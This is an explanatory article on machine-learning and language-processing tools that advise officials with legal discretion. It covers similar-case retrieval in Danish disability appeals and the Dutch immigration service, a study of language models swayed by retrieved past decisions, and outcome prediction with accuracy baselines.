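# Machine learning and language processing as advice to officials who exercise discretion

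## Administrative discretion and the tools meant to inform it

Public agencies decide who gets a disability benefit, which asylum seekers may stay and how much help a family receives with the cost of care. The rules often leave part of the decision to the judgment of the official, the person with legal authority to decide or prepare the case. Some agencies now give their officials software that searches old cases, estimates likely outcomes, checks drafts for mistakes or summarizes long files. Much of this software relies on machine learning, in which a program learns from examples how to turn an input into an answer, and on natural language processing, the branch of computing that handles ordinary text. The software is advisory as long as the official considers its output and still makes the decision.

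### A claim for a cargo bike

In March 2022 a Danish municipality refused to help a family pay for a cargo bike. Their eleven-year-old son had Down's syndrome and poor balance, and could not ride an ordinary bicycle. His parents wanted to use the cargo bike to take him to training and leisure activities and into the countryside. They relied on section 41 of the Danish Social Services Act, which obliged municipalities to cover the "necessary additional expenses" of caring at home for a child under 18 with a significant and permanent loss of physical or mental function, or with a serious chronic or long-term disorder. The expense had to result from the child's condition and could not be one that another provision covered.

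The family complained to the national Appeals Board and lost. In a ruling on this and six other bicycle claims, the Board (Ankestyrelsen, 2023) set the order in which a municipality must consider the questions. The municipality first asks whether the bicycle is an assistive device, for which it pays in full, then whether it is a consumer good, for which it pays half, and then whether it is something ordinary households own anyway, for which it pays nothing. If none of these applies, it asks whether the bicycle is still a necessary additional expense.

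The early branches here work like a decision tree, a chart in which each answer leads to the next question until there is a result, since the Board treats cargo bikes as ordinary household goods. The last branch does not work this way. In one case, the parents explained that their boy would suddenly sit down in the road on walks and had outgrown his pushchair. The Board noted this but held that a car or a walk could still meet the need. In another, the child kept running off from the pushchair and the mother no longer dared to go out. The Board sent that case back because the municipality had not looked into whether a pushchair could meet the need at all. In a third, the municipality had suggested the bus, an electric bike or an electric scooter. The Board reversed that refusal on evidence that the child needed an unusually light electric bike with an unusual frame size, while the other refusals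 stood.

Olsen, Højmark-Bertelsen and Schwemer, in *Applying NLP to Support Legal Decision-making in Administrative Appeal Boards*, worked with the Board on section 41 cases and concluded that no clear metric exists for when a disability is "significant", a disorder "long-term", or an expense "necessary" or "additional". This is slightly overstated for "long-term", since the executive order in force since September 2025, Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse om tilskud til pasning af børn og unge med handicap*, defines a long-term disorder as one that will normally last a year or more. Applying that definition still takes judgment, because someone must forecast how long the child's disorder will last. The same order explains a "serious" disorder as one with serious consequences in daily life, which is just as open to interpretation. A diagnosis does not settle the matter either, although it would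 be the easiest thing for a computer to read from a file. Under Hvidovre Kommune's *Kvalitetsstandarder for børnehandicapområdet* (2025), the guidance of one Danish municipality, the deciding factor is how far the condition reduces the child's functioning, which caseworkers must assess individually.

Legislators can replace some judgment with arithmetic, as Denmark did with the rule on families' extra costs, now in section 86 of the Child's Act. Families, municipalities and interest groups had long found the rule difficult and slow to administer and a source of conflict, according to Social- og Boligministeriet's *Lov om ændring af lov om social service og barnets lov* (2025), the bill that changed how the amount is calculated. Since September 2025, a family with likely extra costs above a fixed minimum has received a flat monthly sum, set at 1,155 kroner in 2026, and only families who document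 much larger costs are reimbursed for their actual expenses. The reform kept the terms "significant", "necessary" and "long-term" in the rule.

### Discretion and its two duties

Discretion is the freedom a legal rule leaves an official to choose between lawful outcomes or to judge whether an open-ended standard is met. A police officer exercises the first kind when choosing whether to fine or warn a speeding driver, and the Danish caseworker exercises the second when judging whether a cargo bike is "necessary".

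Two older books still frame the subject. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky described the officials who deal with the public case by case. Mascini, in *Explaining Inequality in the Implementation of Asylum Law*, takes from Lipsky the point that such officials never have enough time. New cases keep arriving and missing information is slow to collect, so they often settle for what the file or the applicant supplies. A university teaching text, *Discretion*, attributes part of the freedom of police officers, code inspectors and even bus drivers to a lack of supervision. The second book, published in 1969, is by Kenneth Culp Davis, an American professor of administrative law. A review in the *Michigan Law Review*, *Discretionary Justice* (1970), quotes its central question: "what can be done to minimize injustice from exercise of discretionary power".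 Davis proposed abolishing unnecessary discretion and confining, structuring and checking the rest. The Danish flat rate is an example of the first remedy, and the makers of advisory tools hope their tools will contribute to the second.

An official who has discretion has a duty to treat like cases alike and a duty to assess each case on its own facts. The second duty means, as Olsen and colleagues put it, that an agency may not shrink the discretion in the statute by bringing in easy-to-use rules of its own. Lawyers call a breach of this duty fettering. An agency that wrote "no cargo bikes for families with a car" into its manual would be consistent, but it would no longer assess each family's case on its facts. If every caseworker instead weighed every file afresh, the agency would sooner or later treat like cases differently.

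The duty to treat like cases alike and the duty to appreciate the facts of each case fully conflict in practice, and the conflict gets worse when officials have less time. The duties need not conflict in logic, because two cases deserve the same result only if they are alike in every relevant respect, and an official finds out whether they are by fully appreciating the facts. But officials must use discretion to decide which respects are relevant, and they cannot simply look up the answer in an archive of past decisions.

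### Caseloads and split decisions

Time is short in most of these agencies. The Danish Appeals Board decides around 800 section 41 complaints a year, and its managers expect a caseworker to finish about one case a day. In the related scheme that compensates parents for lost earnings, municipalities miss their own deadlines in half of cases (Ankestyrelsen, *Handicapsagsbarometret 2025*, 2025). Dutch justice inspectors warned in 2022 that the immigration service, the IND, had too few experienced staff and was asking relative newcomers to decide asylum claims without enough time to prepare. They said this raised the risk of subjective decisions based on incomplete information (DutchNews, *IND has not enough staff or money to process asylum claims carefully*, 2022).

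The US Social Security Administration (SSA) runs the federal disability programme, and roughly 1,500 administrative law judges hear appeals. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports from government figures that between 2008 and 2019 most claimants waited more than a year for an appeal decision and nearly 110,000 died waiting. It adds that researchers in the 1970s traced wide differences between judges to subjective factors, and that these differences persist.

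Differences between judges in ordinary statistics may arise simply because one judge receives harder cases than another. Giving many officials the same file avoids this problem. Mascini did this in the autumn of 2002 with 98 caseworkers of the IND, from five units in three regions; 94 per cent of those invited took part. All of them read the same invented application, from an unaccompanied minor who had fled Chechnya, and proposed decisions on an asylum permit and a separate residence permit for unaccompanied minors. They did so once after reading the interview reports and again after reading corrections and additions to those reports. Each time they could refuse, grant, or postpone to check or complete the information. Mascini asked them not to discuss the file with anyone.

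| Decision (per cent of 98 caseworkers) | Refuse | Postpone | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum permit, after the reports | 38.8 | 48.0 | 13.3 |
| Permit for minors, after the reports | 54.1 | 29.6 | 16.3 |
| Asylum permit, after the corrections | 8.2 | 66.3 | 25.5 |
| Permit for minors, after the corrections | 51.0 | 33.7 | 15.3 |

Even at the end, half the caseworkers would have refused the permit for minors and about one in seven would have granted it, although they all had the same papers.

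Mascini designed the case to divide Dutch officials, so these percentages do not measure how often they disagreed in daily work. Policy on Chechnya allowed both grants and refusals, and the decision depended on rules about trauma that the ministry had recently rewritten. In practice, caseworkers also consult colleagues and someone checks their decisions, although only 2.5 per cent of the participants thought a check would have changed the result. The study shows that discretion can produce this much disagreement on one file, which is enough to worry an agency.

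Mascini also looked for causes by comparing the decisions with caseworkers' answers to a questionnaire. Caseworkers who felt more work pressure were more willing to accept the file as it stood. Those who favoured a lenient asylum policy granted asylum more often, and this preference was most common among liberals and people who had once worked in aid to asylum seekers. Former employees of the justice system refused more often. Such traits, together with the caseworker's reputation among colleagues, explained only a little over 16 per cent of the variation in granting.

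According to the interviews, several caseworkers in one region refused asylum because an internal memo said abuse counted as serious only if it led to treatment by a physician and at least six weeks of being unable to work or function normally. The other regions had no such memo, and many caseworkers there granted the permit. One caseworker took into account that the applicant had been forced through a minefield while fleeing, which most of her colleagues did not consider. She granted asylum because the policy department had once told her that trauma suffered while fleeing could count.

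A search tool could plausibly cure this last sort of inequality by giving everyone the same memo and the same answer. Inequality that stems from caseworkers' politics is harder to cure. Mascini did find that feedback moved caseworkers towards the common line, with those who had a reputation for strictness granting more often. But he warned that more feedback would make decisions less careful unless work pressure also fell, because feedback takes time to digest. The same must be true of advice from a machine, since somebody has to read that too.

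### What the tools give the official

Most advisory tools give the official one or more of four things. Similar-case retrieval ranks past cases by their resemblance to the new one and shows the official the closest matches. Outcome prediction gives a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance that the Board would uphold a refusal, or a pattern across many decisions, such as the grounds on which one court sends cases back more often than another. Quality flags warn that a draft or issued decision may contain an inconsistency or breach policy; the SSA's system covers roughly 30 such problems. Summaries condense a long file or the policy that applies to it.

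These outputs range from supplying information to recommending a result. A summary or a list of old cases mostly supplies information. A flag goes further because it marks something in the draft that the official should look at again, though it leaves the result open. A probability attached to the case being decided comes close to a recommendation, even if nobody calls it one.

However, what a tool displays matters as much as its method. If a retrieval tool shows the outcome of each past case, and eight of the ten nearest cases were refused, the official in effect has a prediction. For this reason Olsen and colleagues chose not to display outcomes directly in Case Match, the retrieval tool they designed for the Danish Board. By contrast, a chart of one office's reversal rates over five years contains no recommendation for any particular case. A summary can strongly influence an official by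 what it leaves out, as it would if a summary of the Chechen file omitted the minefield. A tool's place on the scale also affects whether the law will treat the result as an automated decision, meaning one that software produced without meaningful human involvement.

Four terms from machine learning apply to all of these tools. The training data are the past examples that developers use to build the system, for instance several thousand closed section 41 files. A label is the recorded answer attached to each example, such as "upheld" or "reversed". A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds the model one example after another, compares each output with the label and adjusts the numbers to bring the output closer to the label. Training ends when the errors stop shrinking on files that the developers held back for testing, and the model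 can then produce an output for a file that has no label yet. For language models, the kind that write summaries, the label is mostly the next word in the text.

A vector is a list of numbers that represents a text so that a computer can compare texts by calculation. In the simplest version, each number counts how often a word appears. A new complaint that contains "bike" three times, "pushchair" once and "insulin" not at all becomes (3, 1, 0). Two old files, counted the same way, are (2, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 4). The cosine, a common measure of similarity, multiplies two vectors position by position, adds the products and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. For word counts it ranges from 0, when the texts share none of the counted words, to 1, when they use them in the same proportions. The first old file scores (3×2 + 1×2 + 0×0) / (√10 × √8), or about 0.89, and the second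 about 0.08. Real systems use hundreds or thousands of numbers per text, and newer ones can give similar vectors to different words with similar meanings.

Such a score measures how similar the texts are. Two files might match almost word for word except that one family owns a car, and under the Board's bicycle ruling that fact could decide the claim.

Labels need at least as much suspicion, because in this field a label is usually an earlier official's decision. Olsen and colleagues treat the Appeals Board's past decisions as the gold standard, which is defensible for the highest administrative body in the field, and they acknowledge that a new case should "probably (but not certainly)" follow its predecessors. The approach is less defensible further down the hierarchy. Mascini's file could have entered a training set as a refusal, a postponement or a grant, depending on which caseworker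 handled it. On the first-round permit for minors, a model working from the file alone could have matched at most 54 per cent of the caseworkers, by answering "refuse" every time, and the labels don't show whether refusal was the right answer.

### Which tasks suit the tools

Glaze and colleagues describe disability adjudication at the SSA as "discretion-laden". The work is also complex, but the agency built tools that its judges and attorneys use in making core decisions. Glaze and colleagues contrast this with the theory, proposed by public administration scholars (Young and co-authors in 2019 and Bullock and co-authors in 2020), that artificial intelligence has most effect on tasks that involve little discretion. The Danish project also applies software to a highly discretionary field, but on a different principle. Its tool helps caseworkers reason from earlier decisions because nobody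 can write the rule down.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as a task. Deciding whether a claimant can work takes a lot of discretion, but the SSA's flags perform only the smaller task of checking a draft for known kinds of defects, and much of that is close to clerical. A sceptic could therefore accept all the facts of the SSA example and still hold the theory.

Glaze and colleagues' history also gives the sceptic some support. Years before the flags existed, the SSA's Appeals Council, its final level of appeal, had mapped the route through agency policy to about 2,000 possible types of decision. It had settled on a narrower definition of a good decision: factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and compliant with policy. Staff then made hundreds of changes to the procedural manual, partly because officials kept misreading vague passages.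 Glaze and colleagues call this groundwork, and say that the agency's rule-based software required such specificity. In effect, the agency first had to remove much of the discretion from the steps that the software would check, though adjudicators still had to judge how much work a person with a bad back and depression could do.

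## Finding similar past cases

Officials have long consulted old decisions. According to Olsen and colleagues, they usually find a similar case because an experienced caseworker or a colleague remembers one, or because someone searches an archive with a poor search function. Similar-case retrieval automates this search. The developers first choose which documents will represent a case. A program then turns those documents into vectors, compares the new case's vector with those of the old cases, ranks the old cases by similarity and displays the highest-ranked ones. At each step someone has to decide what makes two cases alike, and the developers usually make that decision once for all cases.

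### From word counts to a ranking

Raw word counts give too much influence to common words. Nearly every file in an archive of Danish disability complaints contains "child" and "municipality", so two files that share those words may have little else in common. The classic remedy is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, which gives each term a weight in each document:

weight(t, d) = tf(t, d) × log(N / df(t))

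Here tf(t, d) is the number of times term t occurs in document d, N is the number of documents in the collection, and df(t) is the number of documents that contain t. A term that occurs in every document gets a weight of zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. With natural logarithms, a term that occurs in only 10 of 10,000 documents gets a weight of about 6.9 for each occurrence. Developers use several variants of the formula, all of which give more weight to terms that are frequent in one document and rare in the others.

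The program then compares the vectors, usually by their cosine, which in symbols is:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

The division removes the effect of length, so that a ten-page complaint can match a one-page complaint about the same thing.

Suppose that a family asks for help to pay for one-to-one swimming lessons because their autistic son cannot cope in a group. The program counts the terms "swimming", "riding" and "autism" and gets (2, 0, 1). Past case A, about an autistic girl's entrance fee at the public pool, has the counts (1, 0, 1). Past case B, about one-to-one riding lessons for an autistic boy who could not cope in a group, has (0, 3, 1). Without any weighting, the similarities are:

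- new case and A: (2×1 + 0×0 + 1×1) / (√5 × √2) ≈ 0.95
- new case and B: (2×0 + 0×3 + 1×1) / (√5 × √10) ≈ 0.14

Case A ranks first, but B is the better precedent because the test in section 41 is whether the expense results from the child's condition. The boy in B and the boy in the new case both need individual lessons because of their autism, whereas any family might pay to enter a pool. TF-IDF would make the ranking worse. If these three files were the whole collection, "autism" would occur in all of them and have zero weight, and the scores would become 1 for A and 0 for B.

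Counting the word "group" as well would fix this example, but another family might write that their son panics when other children come near. Language models such as BERT, which Google published in 2018, can help because they take each word's context into account. But their vectors still reflect everything in the passage, including the swimming and the riding.

### Representing a Danish appeal

Case Match, the Danish Appeals Board's experimental retrieval tool, came out of the LEGALESE project. According to the University of Copenhagen's project page, *LEGALESE*, the university's law faculty and computer science department ran the project with the Board and the IT company KMD from September 2020 to September 2024, with funding from Innovation Fund Denmark. The partners chose section 41 partly because it drew a large number of complaints and partly because the Board's caseworkers found those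 complaints particularly difficult.

An appeal file can contain doctors' statements, teachers' reports and many other documents. In a workshop, caseworkers helped Olsen and colleagues choose four documents that appear in every closed case and hold the most important information: the municipality's first decision, the family's complaint, the municipality's re-evaluation and the Board's decision.

These documents were too long for the language model, because BERT-type models accept a limited number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The team extended a Danish BERT model from 512 tokens to 4,096, which was usually enough for a Board decision, but many of the other documents were three or four times as long. The team cut these into windows of 4,096 tokens. For each closed case, the program turned the Board's decision and every window into vectors. It kept the window from each document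 whose vector was most similar to the decision's, then averaged the kept vectors into a single vector for the case, giving more weight to those closer to the decision.

A new case has no Board decision yet, so the program compared the windows of the case's three existing documents with the same kinds of document in a closed case and kept the best match for each document. It combined the three similarities using the weights stored for that closed case. It repeated this for every closed case to produce the ranking.

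The decision is a sensible guide because it records what the Board thought was important, but relying on it also repeats the Board's oversights. If a parent made a good point on page 14 of a complaint and the Board never addressed it, the window containing that point would probably score low and be dropped. A caseworker handling a later complaint that made the same point would then be less likely to find that file.

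The plan was to compare three ways of making the vectors. The first was TF-IDF, which has no length limit and so could use the full text. The second was a transformer, the same type of neural network as BERT, adapted to legal language. The third was a similar transformer trained with an extra technique, spectral decoupling, meant to reduce the biases that language models pick up.

### Three rounds of tests

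The tests did not quite follow this plan. The team described them in an undated report, *Automatiseret fremfinding af tidligere administrative afgørelser ved hjælp af store sprogmodeller* ("Automated retrieval of earlier administrative decisions using large language models"). The archive held about 10,000 past decisions on extra costs and lost earnings. Four caseworkers tried the first version on 60 cases, and the second round used another 60.

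| Round | Method | Documents representing a past case | Caseworkers' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT model trained on EU legal texts | All four | Matches more or less arbitrary |
| 2 | TF-IDF with a hand-edited word list | Municipality's first decision and Board's decision | Clearly better, but inconsistent |
| 3 | multilingual-e5, a general-purpose language model | Board's decision only | About the same as round 2 |

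After the first round, caseworkers noticed that the matches often came from the same municipality as the new case, which has no legal relevance, so the team removed place names from the old files. It also dropped the complaints, because they ranged from a few lines to 20 pages and some parents had lawyers while others did not know the law. The team concluded that training on EU legislation and judgments had taught the first model legal vocabulary but not the everyday Danish in which people describe a child's needs. The team could not train a model on the Board's old decisions because they contain sensitive personal data.

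In the second and third rounds, caseworkers' ratings of the matches ranged from 0.0 to 0.5. The report does not define this scale, but the team clearly regarded the ratings as poor. The best matches came in easy cases, where caseworkers had little need for a precedent. In the last round, some caseworkers found nothing useful, while others found usable passages on single points, such as what counts as an ordinary household expense. One caseworker complained that many matches were old, meaning decisions from 2018 to 2021. The team took this as a sign that the Board's practice changes fairly quickly even when the statute's wording stays the same.

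The team concluded that its model did not consistently find legally relevant decisions and that the tool was not fit for use in the Board's work on these cases. The team thought it unlikely that the archive simply lacked similar cases, since it held 10,000 decisions on such a narrow subject. That seems right for easy cases but is less obvious for hard ones, which are often hard because nothing quite like them has come up before.

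The tests cannot show which method is best, because the team changed the documents each time it changed the method, and also removed the place names after round one. Much of TF-IDF's good performance may be due to the word list, which the project's leader and an experienced Board employee had edited by hand. The language models are also old by now, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would do on the same files.

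### Measuring whether a search works

LEGALESE relied on caseworkers' impressions. Researchers in information retrieval more often ask experts to mark the relevant cases in advance and then count how many of them the program finds. Two measures are common for a list of five results:

- precision at 5 = relevant cases among the top five / 5
- recall at 5 = relevant cases among the top five / all relevant cases in the archive

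If the archive holds four relevant cases and two of them appear in the top five results, precision is 0.4 and recall is 0.5. Low precision wastes the official's time, and with low recall the official misses some of the precedents. Precision also depends on how many relevant cases exist. If there is only one, the precision of a list of five cannot exceed 0.2, however good the search is.

For that reason, Mentzingen, António and colleagues (2024) preferred recall when they tested retrieval on cases from Brazil's insurance regulator in *Textual similarity for legal precedents discovery*. The regulator punishes companies and brokers that break its rules, and took 1,113 days on average to decide a case. The researchers drew 50 cases at random and compared every possible pair, 1,225 in all. Three of the regulator's legal experts independently rated, from 0 to 5, how relevant one case in each pair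 would be to analysing the other. The researchers then tried 106 combinations of text preparation and scoring method.

Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from the words that tend to surround it, did best overall, closely followed by TF-IDF. A BERT model trained on Brazilian legal documents did not beat them. This fits the Danish experience, although the Brazilian files were easier to match by wording because inspectors write most infringement notices in similar language.

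Several models scored above 70 per cent on the study's main measure, which averages recall over lists of every length from 1 to 50. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because each case had only 49 possible matches. The longest lists include nearly all of them, and a random ordering would average about 50 per cent. Mentzingen and colleagues also gave a perfect recall score to any case that had no relevant precedent in the sample. Their second measure, recall at 5, is closer to what an official would experience.

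The experts' scores differed a good deal. The first saw at least some similarity in 101 of the pairs, the second in 131 and the third in only 51. The second expert gave the top score to 41 pairs and the first to just two. The BERT model did very well when the researchers measured it against the third expert's scores alone. So if an agency tunes its search to one expert's idea of relevance, all its officials will in effect be using that idea.

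In the case-retrieval task of COLIEE, an international contest in legal information processing, the organisers count a past case as relevant if the new case cites it. This is easier than asking a panel of experts and produces far more test data. But as Mentzingen and colleagues point out, it treats a relevant precedent that the judge failed to cite as a wrong answer, and an official would want a search tool to find such precedents. In the 2021 contest a traditional retrieval method still beat the transformers, while successful entries in the next two years combined BERT vectors with other classifiers.

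### Textual and legal likeness

Two cases are legally alike if the questions an official must answer under the rule have the same answers in both. Searching by text helps find such cases because their files often have similar wording, since people with similar problems tend to describe them in similar ways. But files can have similar wording even though the cases differ legally. This can happen when one fact decides the case, as the family car could in a bicycle claim, or when the same fact matters differently in different settings. A child's poor balance might justify paying for an unusual bicycle but be irrelevant to a claim for special food.

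Some researchers have tried to measure legal similarity more directly. In a 2011 study that Mentzingen and colleagues review, Kumar and co-authors compared four measures on 20 pairs of Indian Supreme Court judgments that five experts had scored. Comparing all the words did worse than comparing only the legal terms or counting the earlier judgments that both cases cited. Shared citations help only where decisions cite one another, and the Brazilian regulator's notices rarely do.

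*JusticeBot* (2023) describes a more laborious method, for a tool that serves people without legal training. Its developers set out the legal criteria as blocks and attach summaries of past cases to them. The user works through the blocks and says which criteria a judge would probably find were met. The tool then shows cases in which a judge did find that those criteria were met, and their outcomes. Riding and swimming lessons could match under this method if both met the criterion that the need results from the disability. However, somebody has to read and encode every case, and users have to answer the legal questions first, even though they may have no idea how a judge would answer them.

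After its tests, the LEGALESE team proposed a compromise. The system would split old decisions into sections, and the caseworker would mark the passage in the new file that raises the difficult point. The program would then compare that passage with the sections. This fits the finding that caseworkers found single arguments more useful than whole cases. The team also wanted caseworkers to rate the matches so that the model could learn what they consider relevant, though the Brazilian experts' scores suggest that those ratings would often conflict.

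### The Dutch Case Matcher

At the Dutch immigration service, the IND, officials judge for themselves which past cases are similar. Their search tool, Case Matcher, looks for terms the official enters instead of comparing whole files. The official can also filter by year, nationality or type of document, according to *Case Matcher*, the tool's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. A document ranks higher if the terms occur in it more often and in combination. If the official groups the results by asylum application, the ranking then depends on the type of document, because experts decided in advance that some documents, such as the applicant's account or a summary of the application, matter more than others.

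The official can copy the legal grounds of an earlier grant or refusal into the new decision. The IND requires its staff to apply current policy and warns that an old decision may no longer fit it. It also requires training and forbids searches for people by name.

The advantage of this simple design is that the official knows why a file came up. The LEGALESE team could explain in general how BERT computes its vectors but not why a particular decision matched a particular case. But an official who searches by keyword finds only what he or she thought to look for. The IND caseworkers who overlooked the minefield in Mascini's experiment would have been unlikely to search for "minefield".

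The register lists July 2021 as the tool's start date. According to *Algorithmic Governance* (Warmerdam, 2025), a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, the IND published the tool then but did not start using it until 2023. Warmerdam interviewed ten current and four former asylum officers from the IND's office at Schiphol airport, all of whom had used Case Matcher.

The officers typed between one and four keywords into the tool, often when a case had unusual features or when they wanted a model for the structure of a decision. One already had the result in mind and used the tool mainly for the wording. Most said that it saved time, but officers who used it every week or for every case were less convinced than those who used it once every few weeks or months. Warmerdam suggests that the gains shrink with frequent use. Frequent users may also check old decisions more carefully. One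 of them said that checking whether an example was still relevant could make the work take longer.

The officers disagreed about copying. One said that colleagues openly copied passages and, when asked for advice, nearly always answered "Just use Case Matcher". Others thought blind copying was nearly impossible because no two cases are similar enough. Several had received no training, although the IND says it is required. Ten of the fourteen found the design outdated or confusing, partly because officers had to restart the search each time they opened a document. They also complained that the results included abandoned cases with empty documents, and some wanted decisions by experienced officers to rank above those by trainees.

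Fourteen people from one office cannot show how common any of this is across the IND. They also described their own conduct, and people tend to notice careless copying more readily in a colleague than in themselves. Warmerdam had used the tool before and acknowledges that this could bias the research. The IND never supplied the internal documents Warmerdam requested, so the thesis has no record of how often officers use the tool or for what purpose.

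### Showing or hiding the outcome

Case Matcher lets the official search directly for past decisions. Its designers kept outcomes off the list of results because they feared automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For the same reason, they did not let the tool draft the new decision. They wanted the caseworker to read the old reasoning and actively decide whether it fitted the new case. The LEGALESE team later added that nobody should require caseworkers to explain why they had or had not used a match, since the tool should not be forced on them.

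Hiding the outcomes protects against over-reliance less than it seems to, because Case Match still gives the caseworker the entire file of each matching case, including the Board's decision, and the caseworker may copy its language. Olsen and colleagues see this copying as a benefit, because similar cases then get similar texts. They are warier of having the program highlight the passage to copy, which could nudge the caseworker into using it. They leave open whether the tool should show the best matches from each category of outcome. This would reveal the outcomes, but it might guard against over-reliance better than hiding them, because an official who sees the closest grant beside the closest refusal has to work out how the two cases differ.

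Hiding outcomes does not make the cases neutral either, at least for language models. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 65 borderline requests for refunds, warranty repairs and the like, along with the written policy and three near-copies of each request as past cases. When the researchers changed the recorded decisions on the past cases from "deny" to "approve", but not the facts, the approval rate of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rose by 39 percentage points. The effect fell to 22 points when they told the model that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria. Three other models also followed the recorded decisions, but the largest Claude and GPT models did not.

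The researchers then removed the recorded decisions from the past cases. In one request, a guest wanted money back because the hot water in a rented apartment ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved it all six times when the past cases were weak claims, such as a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side, and refused it all six times when they were strong claims, such as an apartment with no running water. The six Claude and GPT models showed the same contrast effect, with approval rates 13 to 41 percentage points lower beside strong past cases than beside weak ones.

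Yao and colleagues tested models, not officials, so their figures apply directly only to an agency that lets a language model weigh the retrieved cases. There is some evidence that comparing cases affects people's judgments too. Warmerdam cites a 2020 study by Liodden, which found that asylum officers who compare cases tend to judge credibility more strictly, because a story they have heard before starts to sound invented. A good search tool would show them such stories more often. People who fled the same attack should be expected to give similar accounts of it, but a list of close matches could count against them.

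## Predicting outcomes and mapping patterns in past decisions

Retrieval leaves the official to work out what a few old cases imply for the new one. A program can also use the whole archive, either to estimate how a new case will probably end (outcome prediction) or to describe how an agency's officials have decided cases over the years. A prediction may use only what the agency knows before it decides, while a description can use the entire decision, including the reasons. Some researchers have used information from the decisions themselves to predict outcomes, which makes their predictions look more accurate than they are.

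### From a text to a probability

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as "granted" and "denied". One of the simplest kinds, logistic regression, has a weight for every word or short phrase. The program adds up the weights of the phrases that occur in the text, adds a starting value, and turns the total, z, into a probability:

probability of a grant = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

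A total of zero gives a probability of 50 per cent, and larger totals give probabilities closer to 100 per cent. The program adjusts the weights and the starting value during training.

In *Cognitive Assistance for Administrative Adjudication*, Branting, Yeh and colleagues trained a model of this kind on motions, which are requests to a judge, from a US federal court. For motions to extend a deadline, the weights were 0.285 for "with the consent", 0.310 for "dismiss", 0.319 for "to dismiss", −0.385 for "a stipulation" and −0.735 for "stipulation". Suppose the starting value is 0.5 and no other phrases matter. A motion containing "with the consent" and "to dismiss" scores 0.5 + 0.285 + 0.310 + 0.319 = 1.414, which gives a probability of about 80 per cent. A motion containing "a stipulation" scores 0.5 − 0.385 − 0.735 = −0.62, which gives about 35 per cent.

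A stipulation is an agreement between the parties, so a lawyer might expect it to help a motion much as consent does. The weights only reflect which phrases appeared with which outcomes in the old files, and they can help predict outcomes without being reasons a judge could give. More elaborate classifiers replace the sum with a neural network or hundreds of decision trees, but they also produce a probability, or the more likely outcome if the developers set a cut-off.

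### Tests on administrative cases

Branting and co-authors wanted to help agencies with long backlogs, such as those that decide veterans' and disability benefits. Such agencies hesitate to share sensitive files for an unproven tool, so the team used records that were easier to obtain: 6,866 motions and the judges' orders on them, published decisions of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, and 5,587 decisions about whether the holder of an internet domain name must hand it over to a trademark owner. Their models correctly predicted about 75 per cent of the outcomes for the motions and the veterans' appeals, and 94.4 per cent for the domain names.

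Branting and colleagues proposed to use the prediction to highlight the passages that contributed most to it, so that even an official who disagreed with the predicted result could find the important facts in a long file. In one veterans' appeal, the neural network gave 74 per cent of its weight to a single sentence that turned an apparently moot issue into one the Board could grant. The team had not yet tested whether the highlighting makes officials faster or more accurate.

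Before their study of retrieval, Mentzingen, Antonio and Lobo (2023), in *Joining metadata and textual features to advise administrative courts decisions*, tried to predict whether Brazil's insurance regulator would uphold a charge against a company or broker. They had 1,108 alleged infringements, of which the regulator had upheld 74.9 per cent. Their classifier worked in two stages:

1. The program reduced the text of the first document in the case, usually an inspector's notice, to a set of topics, meaning groups of words that tend to occur together. A collection of decision trees then voted on the outcome.
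2. A second collection of trees combined that vote with the case's metadata, such as the rule allegedly broken, whether the accused was a person or a company, the relevant dates and the length of the notice.

The researchers trained the model on twelve months of decisions and tested it on the following month, and did this for seven successive months. The model therefore learned only from decisions made before those it predicted, as a real tool would have to.

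On the 704 test cases, the two-stage model was right 90.3 per cent of the time, compared with 89.3 per cent for a model using only the text and 85.7 per cent for one using only the metadata. Mentzingen, Antonio and Lobo describe their model as reliably better, but its gain over the text-only model could be due to chance (p = 0.21). They also chose the best of many combinations by its score on the same seven months of cases, which slightly inflates the result. The second stage may still have helped with the most important cases, the 167 charges that the regulator did not uphold. The two-stage model identified 118 of these and the text-only model 105.

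Some of the metadata would be awkward to use as advice, because an official could rarely give it as a reason for a decision. In one example, the date of the alleged infringement made a prediction of "upheld" more likely, while the time the regulator took to decide made it less likely.

### How accuracy becomes inflated

If an agency refuses nine claims in ten, a program that always predicts refusal is right 90 per cent of the time but is useless. Any accuracy figure therefore needs a baseline, the score from always predicting the most common outcome.

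Naili (2023), in *Critical AI Challenges in Legal Practice*, predicted the outcomes of French administrative court cases. The best four-category model was right in 83 per cent of 3,037 test cases. The courts had rejected about 65 per cent of these cases, and the model correctly classified 97 per cent of the rejections but only 45 per cent of the cases in which the claimant won everything.

| Cases | What the model read | Accuracy (per cent) | Baseline (per cent) |
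|---|---|---|---|
| US court motions | The motion and case data | 75 | about 66 |
| US veterans' appeals | Parts of the issued decision | 75 | not reported |
| Domain-name disputes | Parts of the issued decision | 94 | about 91 |
| Brazilian insurance charges | First document and metadata | 90 | 76 |
| French administrative cases | The judgment up to the ruling | 83 | 65 |

The domain-name model has the highest accuracy but the smallest gain over its baseline, because panels ordered a transfer about ten times as often as they refused one. When Branting and co-authors tested another classifier on equal numbers of transfers and refusals, it was right in 90.5 per cent of cases against a baseline of 50, which is much better evidence that the text helps. They do not report a baseline for the motions, but it can be worked out from their other results. The model found 54 per cent of the granted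 motions, and 66 per cent of the motions it marked as granted had been granted. Combined with an accuracy of 75 per cent, these figures imply that the judges granted about a third of the motions, so predicting that none would be granted would be right about two-thirds of the time.

Many researchers therefore prefer the F1 score, which combines precision (66 per cent for the granted motions) and recall (54 per cent):

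F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

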